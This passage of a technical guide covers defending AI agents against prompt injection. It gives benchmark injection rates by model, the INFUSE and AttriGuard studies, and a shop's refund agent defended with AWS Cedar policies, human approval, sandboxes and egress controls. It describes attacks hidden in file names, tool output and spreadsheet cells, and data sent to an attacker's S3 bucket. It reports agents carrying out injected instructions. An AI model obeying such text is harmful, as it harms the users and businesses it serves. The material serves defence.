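| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | – | 20.8% |

According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has 28 scenarios that involve coding, using tools or operating graphical interfaces, and it uses 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. The outside partners make the test more credible than a purely internal one, but Anthropic ran the comparison and also came first in it.

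Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow at least some malicious instructions. Two more models followed in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

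A model's resistance to prompt injection can vary greatly with the setting, so a result from one setting can mislead a buyer about another. VentureBeat reports from the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

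The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent might meet, the true success rate could be nearly 3%. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that runs the model inside its own agent may not get the same protection. In an earlier Anthropic test, an adaptive attacker had a 1% success rate, which PYMNTS reported as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

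### Capable models can still be easy to hijack

*INFUSE* provides evidence from outside the companies that sell the models. It uses 40 long tasks, such as fixing a bug, organising files or deploying an application, and 56 attack scenarios. The attacks try to steal data, tamper with files, gain extra permissions, weaken a system's protections or install malicious software. Nguyen and colleagues hid the attack instructions where an agent would come across them while working, including in file names, configuration files and the output of other programs. The agent worked in an isolated container and could run any command there, one per turn.

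The study covered 19 models and 41,824 runs under attack, 26,220 of them without a defence. A language model judged whether the injected instructions had changed what the agent did, and code checked separately for traces such as altered credentials. On average, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of the undefended runs by the judge's count and 15.4% by the code's. The judge's figure may be too low. In a sample that people also labelled, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the labellers saw the agent comply, though the sample was chosen to include many difficult cases.

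The most capable models weren't consistently the safest. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed injections in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%, while the newer GPT-5.4 was in between at 12.6%. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, were only weakly related to resistance to injections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears to have the best result, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so the figure isn't evidence that it resisted.

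GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step in the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs under attack, so the user would have little reason to look further. Agents working on security tasks weren't reliably more careful, and one such task had an attack success rate of 49.1%.

These rates depend on the whole agent, not just its model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded and repeated them, with the same model and task, in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% worked again, though some of the others might also have failed on a repeat in the original agent. The models' ranking could also differ between agents, so the shop can't simply pick a model from the benchmark's list.

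### The strongest defence in *INFUSE* was a prompt

Nguyen and colleagues compared five defences on five of the smaller or cheaper models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had proved especially vulnerable. The rates below are therefore much higher than those for the full benchmark and are useful mainly for comparing the defences.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
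|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Instructional hardening | Brackets the user's task, tells the model to follow nothing else, and repeats the rule after every result | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | Labels each result with its source and adds a reminder not to obey untrusted data | 25.7% |
| Rewriting | Has the model restate each result as neutral facts | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | Blocks results that a safety classifier calls malicious | 43.8% |
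| Llama Guard | Does the same with a different classifier | 44.0% |

Instructional hardening is surprisingly effective for something a developer can write in a few minutes. Hines and colleagues had found that a warning alone did almost nothing to protect GPT-3.5-Turbo. *INFUSE* tests mostly newer models, and its hardened prompt repeats the warning throughout the task. Either difference could explain the better result, but the test doesn't separate them.

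The effect on ordinary work depended heavily on the model. With the hardened prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 42.4 percentage points more of its tasks under attack, perhaps because injections no longer diverted it from them. GPT-4o-mini gained 8.6 points, but Gemma 3 12B lost 16.9. The rewriting model also processes the injection, and rewriting slightly raised attack success rates for two of the models.

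The comparison is incomplete because four of the five models were tested with the three prompt-based and rewriting defences on only seven of the ten tasks. The attacks were also written in advance, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker knew the hardened prompt and designed an attack to get past it. The hardened prompt is also too broad for the shop, whose agent has to act on customers' requests.

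Nguyen and colleagues also tested adapted versions of two published controls that check an agent's commands against a policy. Neither measurably reduced attacks, which rose from 6.5% to 27.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one of the controls, Progent. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own versions, which had to judge free-form shell commands. Calls to a refund tool with three fixed arguments would be much easier to check against a policy.

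### What a choice of model is worth

Even so, changing the model can protect an agent more than adding a detector, as the cloud-log tests showed. A resistant model also helps against attacks in text that no detector scans, although Sakib and colleagues showed that a model can resist attacks well in tool outputs and poorly in tool descriptions. The shop should test candidate models in its own agent, with attacks on each input surface, and repeat the tests before any upgrade, because a newer model may be better at the shop's work but easier to hijack.

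Suppose the shop receives five injected tickets a day and its model follows 0.2% of them, the rate for a single attempt on Opus 5. That would mean about four successful attacks a year. At £400 each, the shop might accept the loss.

This calculation assumes that every ticket has the same small chance of success, but earlier results suggest that the chance varies between attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates from a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate for 100 attempts would be more than 99%. The reported 63% suggests that the model resisted some attacks almost every time and was much weaker against others.

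An average can hide such a weakness. Suppose attacks on Opus 5 always failed in 27 of its benchmark's 28 scenarios, but succeeded in 5.6% of single attempts in the last one. If the scenarios counted equally, the average attack success rate would be 0.2% for one attempt and about 2% within 15, almost exactly what Anthropic reported. But in the one weak scenario, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed more than half the time. The shop has only a few scenarios, and anyone who wants a refund can send it 15 tickets in an afternoon.

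## How are an agent's tool calls authorised outside the model?

Suppose one of those 15 tickets gets the model to request a £400 refund. No money moves until the runtime passes the request to the payment service. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends checking every request at that point, assuming the model can't be trusted. The check only has to establish whether this agent may take this action for this user, not whether the ticket is an attack.

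The payment service's own code could do the checking, as it does for the shop's refund limit. AWS considers such checks more robust than instructions to the model, but hard to audit once a company has scattered them across many tools. It prefers a single checkpoint for all calls.

### A refund request at the gateway

A gateway is such a checkpoint. Customers attach written rules to AWS's version, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, through a feature called Policy, which became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026)). The steps below follow the shop's refund request through this gateway. They combine the login procedure in HKU SPACE's *Govern AI agent tool access with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* with the rule checks in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

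1. At the start of a session, the runtime fetches an access token from the service that handles the shop's logins. The token is a signed record of who is calling, and the runtime attaches it to every request.
2. The model writes the refund call, and the runtime sends it to the gateway instead of the payment service.
3. The gateway verifies the token and turns away any client that isn't on its list.
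4. The policy engine compares the caller, the tool and the arguments with the rules, then allows or refuses the call.
5. If the rules allow the call, the gateway forwards it to the payment service with credentials that the agent never receives.
6. The gateway records the decision in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service.

When the agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules never allow. A ticket containing injected instructions could still name a hidden tool, but the gateway would refuse the call.

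The rules cover only calls that go through the gateway. If a developer has left the payment service's password in the agent's settings, an agent that can run code could call the service directly and bypass the rules. The payment service should therefore accept requests only from the gateway. In June 2026, AWS added a similar restriction for agents hosted on AgentCore Runtime, which can now refuse any call that doesn't come from the customer's gateway, according to its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

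### Whose permissions does the agent use?

Suppose the shop saves time by giving the agent one account that can read every order and refund any payment. The customer who wrote ticket 4127 can't open another customer's order or approve his own refund. But if his ticket hijacks the agent, the order database and the payment service will carry out the agent's requests, because its account has both rights. This attack, which requires no stolen password or bug in either service, is an example of David C's confused deputy.

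One remedy is to give the agent the same permissions as the person using it. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes how AWS does this for an agent shared by staff in Sales and Finance. When an employee logs in, the login service adds the employee's department to the token. The agent passes this on with its requests, and the database returns only that department's records. Salesforce, the customer-management service, applies its own sharing rules in the same way. If a stranger plants an instruction in a record that both departments read, telling the agent to collect invoices, the instruction fails when the agent is working for a salesperson, because Sales has no access to invoices.

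The attack may succeed when a Finance employee's agent reads the same record. Passing on the user's permissions limits a hijacked agent to what that user could do, but an attacker can wait for a user with the right permissions. In AWS's example, a filter in the application keeps the departments apart in document search. AWS notes that this is a weaker control and recommends separate document collections with their own access permissions where the separation has to be strict.

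The problem with the Finance employee also arises in the shop's morning run. The member of staff who starts it is allowed to grant refunds, so an agent with her permissions can grant the one in ticket 4127. Under David C's rule of thumb, the agent would have the customer's permissions instead. The shop's code could approximate this by starting a separate session for each ticket, with a token that covers only that customer's orders and lets the agent propose refunds but not pay them. AgentCore Runtime can support part of this, because since October 2026 it has been able to restrict each session to its own data even when many sessions share one role.

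AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November that an agent working for an employee should inherit at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs need fewer (Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026)). Soon afterwards, at the company's re:Invent conference, he presented IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity (ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026)). inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* describes this identity as a replacement for having agents work with an employee's permissions.

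The two ideas are compatible if a refund goes through only when the agent has the right to use the refund tool and the employee it works for has the right to grant that refund. Giving the agent a separate identity also lets administrators see in the logs whether the employee or her agent paid the money, and suspend the agent without locking her out.

Time limits on tokens protect less against prompt injection than against theft. A token that expires after an hour is of little use to someone who steals it later that day, but a hijacked agent uses its own token within minutes, while it is still valid. An agent that handles support tickets should therefore not be able to pay refunds until something other than the ticket has established that a refund is due.

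### A rule that caps refunds

Administrators write AgentCore's rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for permissions. Cedar denies calls by default, so the gateway refuses every call if there are no rules. A permit rule allows calls that meet its conditions, unless they also meet the conditions of a forbid rule. The order of the rules doesn't matter.

When Amazon announced the feature, its example was a rule blocking refunds above $1,000. A cap of £100 for the shop could look like this:

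```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amountPence <= 10000 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amountPence > 10000 };
```

The principal is the caller, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway. The amount is in pence because Cedar's comparison signs don't work on decimal fractions. (In a real rule, the tool's name also includes the name of the service that provides it.)

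| Request | Permit rule applies | Forbid rule applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest refund of £40 | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Injected refund of £400 | No | Yes | Refused |
| Injected refund of £99 | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Call to a tool that no rule mentions | No | No | Refused |

The permit rule alone would stop the £400 refund, since nothing else allows it. But if an administrator later added a broad rule that let managers' agents use every tool, only the forbid rule would still limit refunds to £100.

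Neither rule stops the £99 refund, but the cap limits what the attacker can gain from 15 successful tickets to £1,500, down from £6,000. A lower cap would reduce this amount further, but more of the honest customers would have to wait for an employee to handle their refunds.

A rule is also only as reliable as the facts it uses. In AWS's article, one rule combines the customer's membership tier, from the signed token, with the size of the order, from the model's call. AWS points out that the model can't alter the token. A refund amount is also safe to take from the model, because the payment service pays exactly that amount, so an attacker who lowered it would only receive less money.

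Another rule in the same article refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order, but it takes the order date from the model's tool call. If a ticket gives a false date and the model copies it, the rule can allow a refund on an older order. The payment service should look up the date itself.

### Finding mistakes in the rules

Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory between requests. These restrictions let a program called Cedar Analysis translate a set of rules into mathematical formulas and check every possible request, whereas ordinary testing can try only some. It detects rules that can never apply, such as one for customers who are both gold and platinum members, and rules that always apply, such as one for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100.

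Some of the errors it finds are easy for a person to miss. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds below $100 for gold members, while another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum members. The forbid rule overrides the permit rule, so gold members can get no refund at all. In another example, a discount excludes limited-edition products, and an administrator changes it to exclude them only in orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. Cedar Analysis reports that the new version allows more than the old one.

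Administrators can also describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. These checks then run on the result. They can't show whether the shop meant £100 or £1,000, because both caps are logically sound, so someone who knows the refund policy has to read the finished rule.

AWS Greenlight, released as a preview in December 2026, goes further. It uses a language model to draft the rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Greenlight then checks for conflicts and, before the company accepts a change, lists the recorded calls that the change would block (Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026)). A reviewer can immediately see from this list whether a new cap would have stopped hundreds of legitimate refunds. However, if an injection had already succeeded a few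 times, the records would include the resulting calls, and the drafted rules could allow them as normal business.

### Rules over sequences of calls

Cedar evaluates each call by itself, so the cap doesn't limit how many refunds of £99 the gateway allows. In August 2026 AWS added temporal policies, which take earlier calls into account. The announcement, AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer's account and then transfers money to a different one, a sequence that is unacceptable even though each call is acceptable on its own.

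Administrators write these rules in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. The policy engine keeps a history for each session. It records a request event when it authorises a call, a response event when the tool succeeds, and an error event when the rules block the call or the tool fails. A rule can require that a certain event has happened within a time window, count such events, or add up a value across them. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives examples for an agent that transfers money. The last column of the table lists what an injected instruction could still do under each rule.

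| Rule | AWS's example | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Matching values | The agent may transfer money only to an account that an earlier lookup returned | A transfer to an attacker who is also a customer, if the agent looks up that account first |
| Counting calls | The gateway refuses a fourth transfer within five minutes | Three transfers, then three more after the window has passed |
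| Running total | The gateway refuses the transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000 | Any amount below the total, again and again |
| Single-use approval | Each approval allows one completed transfer | Possibly two transfers sent at the same moment, since neither has completed when the engine checks the other |

A running total of all the shop's refunds could still let many injected ones through. If one in ten of its 10,000 daily tickets leads to a refund averaging £40, the shop pays out £40,000 on an ordinary day. The daily ceiling has to be higher than that, and a ceiling of £45,000 would leave room for 50 injected refunds of £99. Counting only refunds with the same order number as the current request works better, because the shop could then refuse a second refund on any order. But the rule can count back at most 24 hours, so the payment service needs its own check for a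 second refund made after that.

A limit on calls per session also depends on what the shop treats as a session. The caller supplies the session's ID, and a new ID starts an empty history, so AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. In the shop, the runtime chooses the ID, so the model can't start a new session just because a ticket tells it to. But if the shop starts a new policy session for each ticket, as it might when it gives every ticket its own permissions, each of 15 tickets gets a full allowance of calls. The payment service should therefore enforce any limits that have to hold across customers.

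The same August release added rate limits to the gateway. These can follow a user's identity across sessions, but they apply per second or per minute, so they don't cap how much an agent pays out in a day. According to AWS's release notes, a request also goes through if the rate limiter has a temporary fault.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, one policy engine can hold at most 25 temporal rules, and changing a rule ends open sessions. Before enforcing a rule, administrators can run it in a mode that only logs what it would have decided. InfoQ (2026) points out that the rules are worthless without a trustworthy record of events, which requires durable storage, consistent field names and strict separation between customers' histories.

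### Agents on more than one cloud

AWS's sequence rules apply only within one AWS account and region. If a request passes through a company's own servers, those servers have to forward a token that links the calls, or the rules don't apply. If an agent read a ticket on AWS and then asked an agent on another cloud to pay the refund, the record of reading the ticket would not carry over.

The providers' designs also differ. AgentCore's policy engine can only allow or refuse a call, while Google's design also includes the option of asking the user. Microsoft's pattern doesn't specify which component should enforce its limits. A company therefore can't simply copy its Cedar rules to another cloud.

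Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Observer that large companies will need to govern agents on different clouds as one environment, but that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved this. She also recommends independent tests when one provider supplies the infrastructure, runtime and security controls. For the shop, such a test could be as simple as sending an over-limit refund request by every route to the payment service.

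### Does the call serve the user's task?

A rule can't determine why the model asked for a £99 refund. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to determine this by running the agent a second time, with the outside text changed so that it can no longer act as instructions. The agent should repeat a call prompted by the user's request, but not one prompted by an injected instruction.

Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard holds it back and has a language model rewrite the tool results that the agent has read. The rewriting has three levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

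- Level 1 turns structured data, which can resemble a tool call, into ordinary sentences.
- Level 2 removes direct address, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send the report.
- Level 3 weakens claims that an action is necessary. A passage insisting that the task requires a payment becomes a claim that the payment is relevant to the task.

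The same agent then chooses its next step again, using the rewritten results. AttriGuard keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed in this second run, because two independent runs would diverge even without an attack. If the second run doesn't call the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call and returns a warning. If the tool and arguments both match, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call fits the user's task. The original run still uses the original text, so the rewriting can't damage details the agent needs.

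He and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with four models and four fixed attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. The table gives the results for two of the models, and its times come from runs under one of the attacks.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that succeeded, no defence | 16.9% | 15.5% |
| Fixed attacks that succeeded, AttriGuard | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | 57.6% | 59.8% |
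| Tasks completed without an attack, AttriGuard | 67.4% | 54.4% |
| Average time per task, no defence | 11 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Average time per task, AttriGuard | 32 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Adaptive attacks that succeeded, AttriGuard | 6.6% | 9.8% |

In the adaptive attacks, a program that knew how the defence worked got 200 attempts at each of 61 randomly chosen cases. It beat AttriGuard in four cases on Gemini and six on Llama. Against the best of the other defences in the same test, it succeeded in 29.5% of cases on Gemini and 24.6% on Llama. With so few cases, the true success rate against AttriGuard on Gemini could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. AttriGuard also ran at level 3 in this test and level 2 in the others, so the table doesn't show how much the stricter setting reduces task completion for these two models. For a third model, GPT-4.1-mini, the stricter setting cut the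 share of tasks completed without an attack from 70.6% to 67.7%.

He and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of robustness. They also exclude tasks in which the user lets outside text fully determine the action, such as an instruction to complete the to-do list in a file. They removed four user tasks and 62 attack cases from the benchmark, either under this exclusion or because the attack involved no tool call. The instruction "Deal with the new tickets" comes close to letting outside text fully determine the action, so the zero in the table may not apply to the shop.

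Ticket 4127 would be a hard case for AttriGuard anyway. AttriGuard's rewriting removes commands but deliberately keeps factual claims, so the rewritten ticket would still contain the false claim that a manager had approved a £400 refund. An agent that relied on that claim would request the refund again. If the second run proposed £40 instead, the outcome would depend on the judging model, which is probabilistic, like any other detector.

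A check of this kind fits after the cap, where it could catch some of the small refunds that the rules allow. Since September 2026, agents on AgentCore's managed harness have been able to run a function before each tool call. The function returns allow or deny, and it could consult a second model.

### When a person has to approve

Human approval makes sense for refunds that are too large to pay automatically but too common to refuse, and more generally for actions that are costly, hard to undo and dependent on facts that no rule can check. Looking up an order doesn't need approval, and deleting the customer database probably shouldn't be available to the agent even with approval.

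Suppose the shop wants an employee to approve refunds between £100 and £500. It has to raise the limit in the forbid rule to £500, because otherwise that rule would override any approval. It then adds a rule modelled on one of AWS's:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"ApproveRefund"::response{
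    eventResource: resource,
    input.orderId: context.input.orderId,
    input.amountPence: context.input.amountPence,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The gateway now pays a larger refund only if the approval tool returned "approved" within the past hour for the same order and the same amount. A hijacked agent can't use an approval for £120 to get a refund of £480. It could still reuse an approval within the hour, so the shop should also make approvals single-use.

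A person has to give the approval. AWS's example of single-use approval uses a balance lookup in place of the approval to keep the code simple, but the agent can make that lookup itself. The shop's approval tool should return "approved" only after an employee has logged in and clicked to approve.

A hijacked agent could write a misleading summary for the employee, so the approval screen should take the order number, amount and recipient from the call that the gateway is holding, and the price paid and any earlier refunds from the shop's own records. It should also show the customer's original ticket, labelled as the customer's words. If the ticket says a manager has approved £400 but the employee finds no approval in the records, she has grounds to refuse.

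Since May 2026, a tool called through AgentCore Gateway can pause mid-call and send a form for the user to fill in, for instance to confirm a refund. The tool's code sets the form's wording, so text in a ticket can't change it. The gateway relays the form to the application, which has to show it to a person. If a developer let the model fill it in, a hijacked model could approve its own request.

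AgentCore's Consent Portal, which AWS introduced in September, lets users review what an agent may access on their behalf before it starts. Users give this general consent before the agent has read any tickets, so it can't replace approval of a refund later requested in a ticket.

AWS's article on Cedar repeats the company's warning about approval fatigue, but cites no measurements of how often tired reviewers approve something harmful. The £100 threshold does limit the number of reviews. If 5% of the shop's 1,000 daily refunds exceed it, employees have 50 to review each day, which takes about four hours at five minutes each.

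The shop can also test its reviewers by adding one fake refund request a day that they should refuse. It won't learn much in the first month, because reviewers who refuse all 30 fake requests could still be approving nearly one bad request in ten.

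## What does isolating tool execution and network access contain?

A gateway can cap a refund because the amount has its own field. Many agents also have a tool that takes a whole program as its argument, and checking fields can't show what that program will do.

Suppose the shop's trade customers attach spreadsheets of damaged goods to their tickets. Language models make mistakes in long sums, so the shop gives its agent a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs the model writes. The agent writes a few lines of Python to add up a claim, and the interpreter returns the total. But a spreadsheet cell may contain an injected instruction, and the model may then write a program that serves the attacker. InfoQ's *Run Untrusted AI Agent Code Safely with Azure Container Apps Sandboxes* (2026) warns that if the agent runs such a program in its own process, the program can steal the agent's API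 keys using only Python's standard library. The shop should therefore run the code in an environment that holds little worth stealing and allows few outbound connections.

### Containers, system-call sandboxes and virtual machines

Programs use files, memory and the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An ordinary container gives a program its own view of the machine's files and processes, but the program shares a kernel with the host machine and every other container on it. Hostile code that exploits a flaw in that kernel can reach the host and the other containers. Google's *Deploying Secure AI Agents on GKE* describes ordinary container isolation as often insufficient for agents.

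A system-call sandbox such as the open-source gVisor intercepts a program's requests to the operating system's kernel and answers them with a substitute kernel that serves only one container. Hostile code usually has to break the substitute before it can attack the real kernel. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts in about a second. It has its own complete kernel, and the computer's hardware enforces the boundary around it.

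| Isolation | What hostile code must exploit to get out | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel it shares with its neighbours | Ordinary web services and build systems |
| System-call sandbox | The substitute kernel, then usually the host's | Google's GKE Agent Sandbox |
| Virtual machine for each session | The software that runs the virtual machines | AWS's AgentCore Runtime and Code Interpreter; Microsoft's Foundry hosted agents, Azure Sandboxes and Dynamic Sessions |

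Code that stays inside the sandbox can do much the same under all three kinds of isolation. It can read the files and credentials in its environment and contact any address the network allows. Stronger isolation protects the host and its other users, so what the shop puts inside the sandbox matters as much as which kind of isolation it chooses.

AWS uses microVMs for both its agent runtime and its code interpreter, and also offers full-sized servers that each handle one session. Microsoft has two products for running untrusted code. Microsoft's *Dynamic Sessions and Sandboxes* lists Dynamic Sessions, which include a code interpreter, as generally available and the more configurable Sandboxes as a preview. Foundry hosted agents run on the same infrastructure as Sandboxes.

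Google's Agent Sandbox, generally available since May 2026, runs on GKE, Google's service for managing containers. It uses gVisor, but customers can substitute Kata Containers, which put each container in a small virtual machine. Two of the warranty agents run on Google's fully managed Agent Runtime. Kannan and colleagues separate sessions and users there using identifiers from the Agent Development Kit, Google's framework for building agents. These identifiers separate data in software but don't isolate hostile code, so a customer whose rules require a virtual machine per session would need to check with Google that the runtime provides one.

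The build system can also reintroduce ordinary containers. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces* warns that if a developer tests an agent's code in a standard build container, hostile code may steal cloud credentials or move into the company's internal systems.

### A separate session for each customer

According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, each user session gets its own microVM, and AWS destroys it and clears its memory when the session ends. Suppose two customers upload receipts at the same moment. In a shared sandbox, code injected through one customer's file could read the other's receipt, or stay in memory until the next customer's session. If each session has its own microVM, the code can read only the file it was injected through.

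The shop would lose this protection if its morning run handled all 10,000 tickets in one session. File permissions wouldn't restore it, because AgentCore's persistent file systems store permissions without enforcing them. The agent is the only user in the microVM, so every access check succeeds.

Starting a sandbox for each ticket can be quick. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, report that Google's system can allocate 300 sandboxes a second in one cluster. At that rate, 10,000 would take about 33 seconds. The rate is Google's own figure, and the 33 seconds don't include the time the agent needs to work on the tickets.

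The provider separates sessions but doesn't record which customer each one belongs to. AWS leaves that record to the shop's own server. Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* similarly warns that the session identifier is sensitive information, because a request with a running session's identifier goes to that session. If the shop's website accepted the identifier from the browser, anyone who learned another customer's identifier could enter that customer's session, even with the virtual machine working as designed. The server should choose the identifier itself after checking the customer's login.

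Long-lived sessions also weaken the protection. InfoQ (2026) reports that Foundry hosted agents keep a home directory and restore it when an idle session resumes. This helps an agent that works on a project for days, but it would presumably also restore a file planted by an injection. The shop doesn't need continuity between tickets, so it can give each one an empty sandbox.

### Where the code can connect

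Egress controls limit which outside addresses sandboxed code can contact. One kind is a proxy that handles every outgoing connection and allows only the hosts on its list. Microsoft's *Control egress* describes the proxy in Azure Sandboxes, whose rules can also specify a path and a type of request. With such rules, the shop could let code download a courier's price list but not upload anything to the same site. The proxy applies the first rule that matches, so a narrow refusal has no effect if a broader permission is placed above it.

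A separate setting for traffic inspection determines whether the rules have any effect. Full inspection enforces them and blocks non-web traffic, apart from lookups through Azure's own name service. Partial inspection doesn't support refusing traffic, and with inspection off, traffic bypasses the policy. InfoQ reports that the sandboxes refuse outgoing traffic by default, but Microsoft's instructions include a step for the customer to set the default to "Deny". A team should try a forbidden address from inside the sandbox, as Microsoft recommends.

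Another kind of control is a private network, which AWS calls a virtual private cloud (VPC). AWS's *Resource management* lists three network modes for AgentCore's code interpreter. Public mode allows internet access, Sandbox mode allows access to AWS's storage service, S3, and VPC mode connects the interpreter to the customer's private network. In a VPC, the customer decides whether to add a route to the internet. The interpreter can reach AWS services through private connections called endpoints, and each endpoint can have a policy that limits what passes through it.

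The customer can also add a DNS firewall. DNS turns names, such as a website's, into network addresses, and the firewall checks each lookup against a list of allowed names. AWS's *Network architecture* describes a firewall with two modes. Enforcement mode blocks lookups of names that aren't on the list, while observation mode only logs them, so a team that forgets to switch to enforcement mode will record an attack's lookups without blocking them.

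Google's VPC Service Controls let a company draw a service perimeter around its own projects. Google's storage and database services then block attempts to copy data to a project outside the perimeter. The controls apply to Google's services instead of network addresses. Kannan and colleagues use a perimeter for the warranty system's database agent and an allowlisting proxy for its shipping agent.

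### A customer file on its way out

Suppose the shop puts the day's order file in the sandbox so the code can compare claims with orders. The file includes every customer's name and address. A trade customer's spreadsheet contains a hidden instruction for the agent to send the file to a website the attacker runs, and the detector misses the instruction.

The model follows the instruction and writes a program to upload the order file. The gateway allows the call because the agent has permission to use the interpreter. The microVM runs the program and lets it read the order file, which the shop put there on purpose. The program then looks up the website's network address, and the attack fails because the name isn't on the DNS firewall's allowlist. Without that firewall, the proxy would refuse the connection.

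Now suppose the shop also saves its reports in S3, and the attacker has an S3 account. The instruction is the same, except that it names the attacker's bucket (a storage area in S3). The DNS firewall answers the lookup and the proxy allows the connection because S3 is on their lists. S3 accepts the file because the bucket's owner allows it. Each control applies its rule correctly, but the rules allow access to all of S3, including other people's buckets.

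Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports that code in AgentCore's Sandbox mode could exchange data with S3 buckets owned by other organisations. AWS provides S3 access in that mode by design and recommends VPC mode to customers who need control over all traffic.

For VPC mode, Sonrai Security recommends an endpoint policy that lists the buckets the code needs. The shop's reports then still reach its own bucket, but the upload to the attacker's bucket fails. A service perimeter makes the same distinction on Google Cloud.

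Services outside the provider's cloud are harder to divide up this way. Microsoft's example of an egress rule allows every address that ends in github.com, a site where anyone can open an account. If a service includes the account name in the web address, the shop can put that name in the rule. Otherwise the proxy can't distinguish the shop's account from the attacker's by the address alone.

Inspecting outgoing data is a weaker alternative. AWS describes data loss prevention, which scans outgoing content for sensitive material, as a supplementary layer whose effectiveness varies with the type and volume of data. AWS's network firewall can also alert when an unusual amount of data leaves, but it could miss a leak of 10,000 names and addresses. At 100 characters each, they come to about one megabyte, which is smaller than many photographs customers send.

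### Credentials inside the sandbox

Sandboxed code may need a credential, for instance to fetch the order file from storage. On AgentCore, any code in the microVM can get the credentials of the agent's role from a local service, so the attacker's program can get them too. AWS therefore tells customers to give the role only the permissions the agent needs, and no more privileges than those of the people or programs that can start the agent.

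An attacker could copy the credential and use it from another computer, bypassing the sandbox's proxy and logs. Google limits this by tying an agent's token to a certificate and to the runtime where the agent is authorised to work, so a copied token can be useless. Neither this binding nor an expiry time stops hostile code from using the credential inside the sandbox.

Keeping the credential out of the sandbox prevents the theft altogether. The program sends its request without a token, and a proxy or gateway outside the sandbox adds one. Microsoft's *Secrets* explains that Azure stores keys with the settings for a group of sandboxes rather than in the sandboxes' environment variables. The egress proxy can insert them into requests. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes the same arrangement on its platform, and AgentCore Gateway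 adds credentials to tool calls in the same way.

A proxy that adds tokens can also keep the program from logging in to the attacker's account on the approved service, by replacing whatever token the program sent with the shop's own. This works only with services that identify the account by that token. Even then, a request made with the shop's token may still publish something where the attacker can read it.

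Modal's *Inject Secrets into a Sandbox with a proxy Sidecar* notes that sandboxed code never sees the key but can still make unlimited calls with it, and suggests limiting the call rate or the permitted paths at the proxy.

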